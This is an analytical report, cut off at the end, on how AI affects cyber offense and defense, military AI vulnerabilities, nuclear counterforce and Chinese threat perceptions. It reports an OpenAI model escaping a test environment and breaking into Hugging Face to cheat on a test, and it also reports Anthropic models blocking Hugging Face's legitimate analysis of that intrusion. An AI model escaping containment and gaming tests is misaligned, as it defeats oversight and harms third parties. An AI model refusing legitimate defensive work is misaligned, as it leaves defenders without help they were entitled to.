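Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response to Ukrainian drone strikes on refineries as far inside the country as Moscow. One reason may be that refineries are not part of its means of retaliation. Another may be that the campaign grew over more than two years, from about a hundred drones a month to thousands, so no single month brought the kind of sudden loss that leads to war in Powell's model.

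## AI that finds software flaws: attack and defense in 2026

Ukraine's drone campaign grew slowly partly because people had to build every drone. Cyberattacks don't have that limit, so a lead in them could come closest to appearing overnight. Finding, exploiting and repairing a flaw in a program are all software work, so a better AI model can speed up all three as soon as it is running.

### From discovery to repair

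A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone misuse a program, for example to crash a server or take control of it. If the program's developers don't know about the flaw, it is a *zero-day*. When a well-meaning researcher finds one, the usual sequence is:

1. The researcher confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
2. The researcher tells the software's maintainers privately, a step called *disclosure*.
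3. The maintainers write and test a *patch*, a change to the program that repairs the flaw.
4. They release the patch.
5. Everyone who runs the software installs the patch on their own machines.

A patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and once it is released, attackers can learn that the flaw exists and study the patch to see what it repairs. Suppose maintainers take two weeks to write a patch and a company takes three months to install it. Halving the writing time would shorten the company's exposure by one week, when few outsiders know about the flaw, while halving the installation time would shorten it by more than six weeks, when any attacker could know.

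### What Anthropic's Mythos model found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), one flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

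Anthropic did not release the model to the public, because it had no safeguards strong enough to stop people from using the model for attacks. Instead it gave access to 11 large organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. In June it added about 150 more, some of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If so, defenders had a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months from the April announcement.

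They have used it mainly to find flaws, and repairs have been much slower. The figures below cover *open-source* software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The May figures come from an Anthropic update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), and from its public dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quotes. The later figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an outside check by Garrity (2026) for the security company VulnCheck.

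| | 22 May 2026 | Nearly five months after launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws found, by the model's own count | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 on Anthropic's dashboard, 202 in its detailed ledger |

Even on the higher count, maintainers patched only about 22 flaws a week between the two dates. At that pace, they would need nearly two years to repair the roughly 2,000 they already know about. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code have done better. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and business customers used a less capable Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. There seem to be too few people to check and approve repairs.

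The raw counts also overstate the danger. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model had rated serious and found that 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were serious. Garrity compared ratings in the ledger and found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of flaws serious, while the maintainers agreed on only 51.3 percent.

In his blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic's best outside evidence is for a different skill, carrying out attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. If Schneier is right, Anthropic never had much of a lead in finding flaws, and keeping Mythos private protected people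 less than it seemed to.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70 percent of websites. Developers had known since 2024 about the problem behind one of the October flaws, but the repair repeatedly stalled. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, the foundation that looks after PHP has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

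In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif found that two flaws could let an outsider take over a server. They used an AI model, but a person chose where to look, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Researchers at Wiz, another security company involved, said the work was close to the limit of what people could do unaided (Help Net Security, *PHP2Shell*, 2026).

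The maintainers planned to release the patches together with a public warning, but news of the flaws leaked. Most of the times below come from *PHP2Shell* by Fastly, a company that carries and protects web traffic.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official reference numbers appear on forums |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward by a day |
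| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the patches |
| 23–24 October | Intruders take over firewalls in four countries |
| 19 November | More than half of the affected servers are still unpatched |

In its *News Archive* (2026), the PHP project urged all users to update immediately. Britain's cyber security agency advised organizations to consider taking offline any system they could not fix right away. London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and Australia's cyber security agency took websites down as a precaution, which disrupted public services before anyone had reported much damage from an actual attack.

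Nobody had reported mass exploitation by late October. In mid-November ITPro counted millions of attempted attacks but only a few confirmed break-ins. The flaws were hard to exploit reliably, and an attacker had to prepare separately for each version of the software.

A well-prepared attacker could still break in. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* describes how intruders targeted 240 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea and took over 24. They got into a network affiliated with the US government and stole login credentials. The security company Dream, which uncovered the campaign, found signs that the intruders had used American and Chinese AI tools. It suspected a link to the Chinese state but did not name a group. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*,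 the intruders had prepared for nine versions of the firewall's software, and the manufacturer confirmed the break-ins on 29 October.

These intrusions began two days after the patches came out. Four weeks later, over half of the more than 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). Many may stay that way, because nearly 73 percent of PHP installations were running versions the project no longer supports. Patching late also does nothing about passwords intruders have already taken, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out.

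### Outages from hurried patching

Installing patches without testing them may break an organization's own systems, but testing each one properly leaves the organization exposed for longer. Microsoft's November release fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026).

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The FAA outage stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. According to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, believes the likely cause was a rush to install patches.

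That explanation is well supported for only one of the outages. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed PHP patching for the failure of an internal NSA network that carries classified information (KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and the FAA's trouble began with a new router. The government and most of the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages.

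### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, CNAS, 2025) argues that AI may favor attackers. The best models are expensive to run, so a defender may be unable to afford them for its whole network, while an attacker can aim one at a single weak spot. AI may also eventually carry out whole attacks faster than people can respond. And attackers can tolerate unreliable software, since a failed attempt does them little harm.

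In *Deception and Detection*, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer (2026) takes the opposite view. He argues that AI is bad at the creative deception that attack depends on and good at the pattern recognition that defense depends on. He expects a short period of easy attacks on organizations that are slow to adopt AI, then a lasting advantage for defense. He also thinks attackers tend to face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control.

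Lohn's study for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sorts the arguments into five types:

- changes to the digital systems that need defending
- the hardening of those systems
- the tactics of attack and defense
- the incentives for new attackers
- the effects on wider conflicts and crises.

It predicts that defenders will gain more than attackers if AI can do defensive work reliably and defenders can keep up with the faster discovery of flaws.

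Both sides can cite an incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. This was close to the automated attack Withers had expected. But Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, where Maschmeyer restates his case, stresses that Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost at once with the help of its own AI. The model was easy to notice because it had taken 17,600 actions in four days, about three a minute, though a state's hackers would presumably have told it to be less conspicuous.

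The incident also showed that restricting AI models can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the break-in with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company had to use Chinese models.

| Assessment | Prediction | Support in 2026 | Difficulty in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | AI may help attackers more | The firewall intruders succeeded although about nine in ten attempts failed | Anthropic could afford to scan over 1,000 open-source projects; checking and repair were the bottleneck |
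| Maschmeyer | Attackers gain briefly, then defenders gain for good | Hugging Face's AI caught the intrusion | AI has found flaws that experts missed for decades, which looks fairly creative |
| CSET | Defenders gain more if they can keep up | Well-staffed companies repaired flaws quickly, while volunteers fell behind | The prediction is so conditional that little could refute it |

Maschmeyer could reply that finding a flaw is different from deceiving the people who guard a network, and there is less evidence from 2026 about deception. So far, CSET's condition explains the most. The pattern also resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which extra effort helps the attacker until the defender can cover everything. AI may eventually find and fix most serious flaws before a program ships, but tens of millions of servers are still far from that point.

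### Why war is harder than crime

A criminal can try a million servers and profit from the few that fail, but a military attack usually needs particular systems to fail at a particular time. The firewall intruders succeeded in about 10 percent of attempts, which was plenty for spying. If an air force needed five specific radar networks to fail together and had one try at each, a 10 percent success rate would give it one chance in 100,000 (0.1⁵). Even a 90 percent success rate would give it only a 59 percent chance. Repeated tries would improve those odds but might also alert the defender.

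CNAS notes that cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although many experts had expected them to be decisive. Sophisticated attacks took months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so commanders could not easily adapt them as the war changed.

States can prepare for a war by breaking into computer systems long before it starts and waiting, but a defender may close a way in without knowing that anyone was using it. Suppose an attacker has five ways in, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of closing each month. After six months, any one of them has a 53 percent chance of still being open, but the chance that all five are open is only 4 percent.

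*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on what cyber operations can achieve, and that AI eases it. In the same example, a state with enough capacity to keep three independent ways into each network would have a 58 percent chance of still having at least one way into all five after six months. That is a large improvement, but the odds are still poor for a government that would face heavy retaliation if the attack failed.

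AI also makes hidden access less durable by helping defenders find and repair more flaws. A state that expects to lose its access soon has a reason to use it early, as in a preventive attack. Maschmeyer similarly worries that attackers who expect AI to learn their methods might put everything into one massive operation while they still can, and lose control of it.

### When a military's own AI fails

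A state that has gained an advantage from AI can also lose it suddenly if an enemy disrupts the software. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, examines this danger to military systems and essential services. From five scenarios, RAND drew five findings:

- If Britain's AI looks vulnerable, its defenses become less credible to enemies and allies.
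- Attacks on AI may tip the balance toward offense.
- Officials may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction, or to identify the attacker.
- Groups other than states can also carry out such attacks, which makes it harder still to know who is responsible.
- Where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, an attack on the conventional side could accidentally affect the nuclear side.

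An army that relies on an AI system could lose more when the system is disabled than it gained by adopting it. If an army cut its targeting staff from 2,000 to 20 because it had Maven, and an enemy then disabled Maven, the army would be far worse off than if it had never bought the software.

Such attacks may not be easy. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) found that many attempts to hide objects from military image-recognition software were impractical because the attacker would need to know too much about the system. Ordinary camouflage may be the bigger problem, as it has been for automatic targeting in Ukraine. But the study covers only one kind of attack, and AI has since made expert knowledge easier to get. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems*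 adds that attacking an AI system often takes less skill and money than building one, and that making a system more robust often makes it perform worse.

RAND's finding about malfunctions matters most in a crisis. Suppose a targeting system has a 1-in-20 chance of breaking down by itself in any week, and in peacetime an enemy has a 1-in-200 chance of disrupting it. If the system fails, there is about a 9 percent chance that an enemy is responsible. If a crisis raises the enemy's chance of disrupting it to 1 in 20, that figure rises to about 51 percent. Officers would see the same failure, but in a crisis they would have much more reason to think that a war had begun. If the NSA's classified network had failed during a confrontation with China, American officials might have found it harder to believe that a bad patch was the cause.

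RAND recommends recovery plans, fallback options and agreed ways for rivals to communicate after an incident. Keeping enough trained staff to work without the software would be the most dependable fallback, but it would give up much of the saving that made the software attractive.

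## Whether an AI lead could disarm a nuclear rival

An attacker today would have much better sensors and missiles than the United States had when Kaysen studied a first strike in 1961, and a large lead in AI might improve them further. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make a disarming strike affordable. The attacker would have to stop the rival from launching on warning, destroy its silos, mobile launchers and submarines, and shoot down any missiles the rival still managed to launch. Its leaders would also have to be willing to use nuclear weapons first. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* covers the engineering in more detail.

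### How close to perfect a strike must be

Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five launchers survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one (0.9 to the power of 1/100).

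That 99.9 percent must be the combined chance of finding a launcher, reaching it and destroying it. Sending more warheads improves only the chances of reaching and destroying it. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each launcher, its chance of destroying all 100 is at most 0.6 percent, however many warheads it aims at the ones it finds.

### Silos

Missile silos are easy to locate because they don't move and satellites have photographed them for decades, but they used to be hard to destroy. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press summarized their 2017 research in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now. At 90 percent, an attacker that fires two warheads at each of 200 silos should expect two silos to survive,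 if the warheads fail independently.

Better guidance brought most of that improvement, which is consistent with the silo formula, and AI might improve guidance further. By Pimpale's figures, a 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a silo if the missile had a CEP of 50 meters, and 0.3 kilotons would be enough with a CEP of 10 to 15 meters. Such small explosions would produce little fallout. Pimpale thinks this could reduce an attack's death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order one.

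The rival can still launch its missiles before the warheads arrive. An ICBM gives about 30 minutes' warning, but a submarine close to the coast could fire on a low path and hit a target far inland in about ten minutes. The Scowcroft Commission's argument about timing assumed that only ICBMs threatened the silos. Accurate submarine warheads weaken that argument even without AI, though a low path usually makes them somewhat less accurate.

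Preparing such an attack might give it away. Pimpale describes a scenario that Lieber and Press published in 2006, in which the United States fires 2,890 warheads at 799 points in Russia. To have enough submarines in position, the navy would have to keep some at sea past their return dates. If Russia noticed, it could send its own submarines to sea and move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons.

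### Mobile launchers

Russia and China both carry some of their ICBMs on large trucks, which would scatter in a crisis. In peacetime the trucks mostly stay in garrisons at known locations, so an attacker who struck without warning could treat them as fixed targets.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Radar satellites can now detect a moving truck at night and through cloud. According to Pimpale, they pass over a given area about every half hour, but the United States and China are both working toward continuous coverage, and the first of a new series of American satellites is due to launch in 2028. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) adds that a launcher usually travels with guards and a separate warhead crew, whose vehicles and radio messages also reveal its location.

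AI is well suited to sorting all this data. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can process, and that pictures of launchers on parade in Beijing could help train software to recognize them.

But the launcher keeps moving after the satellite has seen it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that the attacker still has to pass on the location, launch a weapon and wait for it to arrive. A truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometers after half an hour, an area of about 1,260 square kilometers. After ten minutes the area is about 140 square kilometers. Roads narrow the search, but the attacker must either steer the warhead to a new position in flight or bombard the whole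 area. Bombarding it would take many large warheads, so the strike would no longer be the precise, low-casualty one that Pimpale has in mind.

Hiding launchers is also cheap. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) concluded that China's launchers might not survive an American nuclear attack, but that fairly simple countermeasures would make it doubtful that radar satellites could keep track of them. Pimpale agrees that a defender could, within months, cover remote roads with metal mesh to block radar and cloth to block cameras. The attacker might then use lasers to detect exhaust gas leaking through the mesh, and the defender could respond by sealing the tunnels or switching to electric power. By then the defender would have spent heavily on something like the fixed shelters that the United States considered and rejected for the MX missile.

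To disarm a rival, an attacker must find every real launcher, and decoys make this harder even for accurate software. Suppose a country has 100 real launchers and 900 decoys, and an AI system classifies each vehicle correctly 99 percent of the time. On average it flags 99 real launchers and nine decoys, which is a manageable target list. But the chance that it flags all 100 real launchers is only 37 percent.

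### Submarines

Missile submarines are hard to find because radar can't penetrate seawater and sound gets distorted as it travels through a noisy ocean. Modern ones are so quiet that submarines have collided without detecting each other. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so an attacker would have to destroy every submarine.

The United States has come close to this before. Lieber and Press write that it trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea for periods during the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisy then, and many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach their patrol areas. The United States held this advantage on and off from the 1960s to the 1980s, but Pimpale thinks the country has probably lost it since.

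AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor and help underwater drones follow a submarine without human control. Each method has its own physical limit, and Pimpale accepts that none would be enough alone:

| Method | What it detects | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive sonar | Sound from the submarine | Background noise |
| Active sonar | An echo from the hull | Range of roughly 50–100 km; reveals the searcher |
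| Magnetic sensors | The metal hull | At twice the distance, the signal is an eighth as strong |
| Radar satellites | The wake at the surface | Deep or slow submarines; sea ice |
| Laser satellites | The hull, down to about 200 m | Cloud; sea ice |
| Underwater drones | A submarine nearby | Battery life, engine noise, communication |

Pimpale suggests that the attacker could wait for clear weather before using laser satellites to look for submarines. If the rival has two submarines at sea and each has an even chance of a clear sky, the attacker can see both on about one day in four. With ten at sea, it could see them all on only about one day in 1,000, and by then the positions of any it had seen earlier would be out of date.

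Forecasts differ, partly because they cover different periods. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) judged that missile submarines would probably lose their advantage over the following 30 years. Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* examined quantum sensors, satellites, acoustics and AI. It found only one real improvement, an incremental gain from using AI to process passive sonar, and no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are hard to find now. Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) notes that navies can use the same sensors and drones to protect their submarines from pursuers. Pimpale replies that studies like these assume both sides progress together, whereas an AI lead might give one side many years of extra progress.

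An attacker would need to track every submarine almost continuously until the weapons arrive, because a submarine can quickly move out of lethal range. Pimpale puts that range at 2.25 miles for a one-megaton nuclear depth charge, and a submarine moving at only 5 knots would travel that far in about 24 minutes. To make tracking harder, a submarine can go deeper, slow down, release decoys that play recorded submarine noise, or pass friendly warships that listen for anything following the submarine.

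### Command networks

An attacker might instead try to keep the order to retaliate from getting through. Better software would help most directly with this task. Nuclear command systems contain a lot of old code, and AI has recently found flaws in civilian programs that people had overlooked for decades. The most sensitive systems have no internet connection, but the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges even though their control systems were also offline.

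An attacker has to test its malicious code on a model of the rival's network, because testing it on the real one might look like the start of a war. Winter-Levy pointed out that the model can be no better than the attacker's knowledge of the network, which is very secret. The American network has more than 150 components. The defender can also use AI to find and fix flaws in its network first.

Even a successful attack would mostly delay retaliation. Killing the rival's leaders would delay it by about ten minutes, by Pimpale's rough guess, and would also remove the people who could surrender. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Russia has a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same situation. Winter-Levy described it as automatic, but Horowitz and Pimpale both say it passes the decision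 to surviving officers. A submarine that has lost contact still has its missiles, so the attacker would have to find and sink it before its crew decided what to do.

AI could also give the defender back some minutes to respond. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI would be hugely useful for early warning, as long as the president still decided whether to launch.

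### What missile defense changes

An attacker that can shoot down the surviving missiles does not have to destroy every launcher. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against ICBMs, and each has about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance to 96 percent, but then the whole stock covers only 11 warheads.

The table below returns to the 100 launchers and assumes that each carries one missile with one warhead, and that every failure is independent.

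| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of stopping each surviving warhead | Chance that nothing gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0 | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 98% | 90% |

A very good defense therefore makes a 95 percent strike roughly as effective as a 99.9 percent one. The defense helps less if each missile carries several warheads. With three per missile, the 90 percent in the last row falls to 74 percent. If the attacker misses one submarine with 100 warheads, a defense with a 98 percent chance of stopping each warhead has only a 13 percent chance of stopping them all.

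The calculation also changes if failures have a common cause, such as a decoy that fools every copy of the same tracking program. Suppose an attack has a 95 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 5 percent chance of destroying none because of a hidden flaw. The average is the same as before, but the chance of complete success rises from 0.6 percent to 95 percent. Missile defense becomes far less useful, however, because the attacker has a 5 percent chance of facing all 100 launchers. With independent failures, it could plan its defense around ten, since there is only about a 1 percent chance that more survive.

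An attacker would not know in advance which kind of failure to expect. AI may make shared failures more likely, because the same model could process data from every satellite and guide every interceptor. The rival might also be able to plant a flaw that causes such a failure. Interceptors have to tell warheads from decoys, and Winter-Levy noted that a rival could alter its missile tests to mislead any AI trained on data from them.

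### Whether AI could make it affordable

Pimpale's main argument is that AI could reverse the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. In his illustration, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles can always afford to overwhelm the defense. If AI cuts the attacker's price for an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival, which lacks the AI, still pays $1 million for a missile, the attacker can cancel each dollar the rival spends on missiles for 10 cents.

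He argues that building rockets and satellites is largely office work. At two American launch companies, research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. Components also require a lot of engineering time. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

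This evidence doesn't support savings as large as the illustration requires. The illustration cuts the interceptor's cost from $10 million to $100,000, a factor of 100, while Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Even a tenfold cut is ambitious. If AI made research, sales and administration free, 31 to 51 percent of the two companies' costs would remain, so their spending would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, they would also have to cut the cost of building and launching by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

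The illustration also assumes one interceptor per missile. If a missile carries three warheads and the attacker fires five interceptors at each warhead, it needs 15 interceptors. At $100,000 apiece, they cost $1.5 million, which returns the advantage to the side with the missile. Basing interceptors in orbit raises the cost further, because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If one in 50 is within reach when a submarine fires, the attacker has to buy 50 for each one it can use.

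Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors in orbit would cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each. Winter-Levy mentioned a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The systems differ, but the second estimate is 175 times the first, which gives some idea of how much Pimpale expects AI to save.

The weakest step is probably the assumption that the rival's costs stay the same. Pimpale thinks an attacker would need two to four years to build the network for finding submarines and three to five to build the missile defense. The American lead is about seven months, so unless it grew a great deal, China would have AI as good as the original American model years before the United States finished building. Pimpale thinks a lead could grow, since better AI speeds up AI research and governments may stop secrets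 from leaking. But then his argument depends on a lead of several years, which no country has now.

He also acknowledges that AI may be better at designing an interceptor than at producing 100,000 of them, because much of what makes a factory work is experience that nobody has written down. Physical tests also take time. If they take up half the length of a project, an AI that did all the design work instantly would make the project only twice as fast.

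### What could change without visible construction

| Task | What new software could improve by itself | What the attacker would still have to build or deploy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silos | Aim, slightly; planning | Little, for a state that already has accurate missiles on submarines |
| Mobile launchers | Recognizing vehicles in images | Enough satellites for continuous coverage |
| Submarines | Picking out faint sounds; steering drones | Satellites, drones and underwater sensors |
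| Command networks | Finding flaws and breaking in | Weapons to destroy satellites and transmitters |
| Missile defense | Telling warheads from decoys | Thousands of interceptors |

A navy with a large network of underwater microphones could install a better program and detect submarines it had been missing, much as an air force could update drones it already has. The rival would see nothing new. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Sanchez found that AI helps most with passive sonar, though the gain looks small so far.

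Missile defense is at the other extreme. Pimpale concedes that nobody can disguise large fields of interceptors or a satellite constellation designed to shoot down missiles. The rival would have years to respond, perhaps by adding warheads or covering its roads.

Satellites fall in between because they have civilian uses. Pimpale suggests that the United States could secretly adapt Starlink, the satellite internet network, to receive radar echoes, and that China could do the same with its planned Qianfan network. A rival would then see the satellites but might not know what they could do. The secret would be valuable because a rival that knew it needed mesh and decoys could put them in place in only months. The many engineers who built the satellites would also have to keep the secret.

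### Whether a leader would try it

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that even AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities could make a disarming strike reliable. The attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. An AI could simulate the attack, but it would have no real attacks to check the simulations against.

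An attacker could test some parts of its plan. The United States, for example, practiced following Soviet submarines for years, and it can fire interceptors at test missiles. But an attacker could not test all the parts together, or against tricks the rival was saving for a war. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, for the stronger claim that no computer could combine the sensor data well enough. That claim is harder to accept, because a problem that is impossible to solve in general may still be solvable against a particular rival that hides its weapons badly.

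Fearon thinks defenders have plenty of cheap options. They can choose patrol routes at random, which no AI can predict without seeing the random draw. They can isolate their command computers more strictly. He passes on a colleague's suggestion that missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarines can't follow. If missile defense ever became nearly perfect, a state could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. A state could also smuggle small bombs into its rival's country, though they would be harder to guard there, and their discovery could start the war they were meant to deter.

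His confidence applies best to large arsenals. He uses North Korea as an example of a poor country whose nuclear weapons make it fairly secure. But an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten launchers has a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten, and with a 99 percent chance for each, that rises to 90 percent. This arithmetic supports Lieber and Press, who expect the strongest countries to keep their forces safe while weaker ones struggle.

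Lalwani asked what a president would do if an AI system reported, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to judge the system's reliability as well as its answer. Suppose it reports a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, but there is a one-in-four chance that the true figure is 95 percent. The chance of destroying all of them is then 68 percent instead of 90. The remaining 32 percent includes the loss of one or more cities, and few political aims would be worth that risk. Lalwani allowed that AI progress too fast for the rival to respond to could change the calculation.

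Fearon worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Horowitz explains how AI could add to that fear even if it could not disarm a rival. A state that doubts its second-strike forces may be tempted to automate its early warning or let junior commanders launch, while a state that trusts them has little reason to take risks with AI. Developers would have to train the warning software on simulated attacks, since they have no real ones to use, and tired officers might trust it too much. Horowitz thinks full automation is unlikely, because armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of them.

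He also expects people to overrate new AI systems at first and sometimes to underrate them later. If both sides overrate the attacker's tracking software, the attacker becomes more willing to strike and the defender more willing to launch on warning. The defender could reassure itself by testing whether its submarines and trucks are easy to find, but it can only test them against the sensors it knows about.

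## How China and American officials respond to a feared AI gap

Chinese researchers and participants in American exercises have both reacted to AI leads that nobody had shown to exist. The researchers, who study nuclear weapons, worry that American AI will be able to find China's missiles. The exercise participants often wanted to sabotage China's AI system when they learned that China had pulled ahead.

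### What Chinese researchers fear

Chris Buckley, the chief China correspondent of *The New York Times*, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and published his findings on 23 November 2026. According to Stanciuc's summary of his findings, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (2026), the researchers fear AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, leaving too few to retaliate.

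Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that if the United States built AI and other technologies into its nuclear decision-making, it could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* describes this as a scenario, and the United States has not demonstrated such a reduction.

Deciding faster would hardly help a country planning a surprise attack on silos, because it can take as long as it likes to decide. Speed would help more against mobile launchers, which may be in the open only briefly. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that China fears an immediate strike on any weapon that leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

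Suppose a satellite spots a truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour, and a warhead needs ten minutes to reach it. If the Americans take 15 minutes to decide, the truck could be anywhere in an area of about 870 square kilometers when the warhead arrives. If they take 90 seconds, the area shrinks to about 185 square kilometers. Most of the remaining delay is the warhead's flight, which faster decisions can't shorten. The president would also have to be willing to decide within 90 seconds to start a nuclear war.

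Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Buckley that China has to consider that, in an extreme case, the United States might use AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defense together to weaken Chinese retaliation. Warsaw Pact officials had a similar fear in the 1980s about new American missiles and Reagan's proposed missile shield.

These are researchers' views, not official policy. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that Buckley's article contains no official Chinese statement. Buckley's article also does not show that AI can already locate hidden or mobile missiles. Researchers who want money for countermeasures have a reason to stress the American threat.

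*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of a similar number of Chinese articles, gives a different impression. It covers articles from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals linked to China's armed forces. Many were about using AI to speed up China's own *kill chains*, the steps from finding a target to destroying it. A professor at a military university hoped AI would open a new generational gap between China's forces and those of developed countries. The RAND team found little discussion of escalation or of AI that escapes human control.

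The two reviews can both be right, because fearing an American attack is different from worrying that your own software might start a war. Buckley's material is also more recent. It includes a 2026 study in which two Chinese military institutes warned that AI could amplify false information and distort decisions throughout the chain of command. Wang and colleagues also caution that journal articles may not reflect what the armed forces do.

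### What China has built

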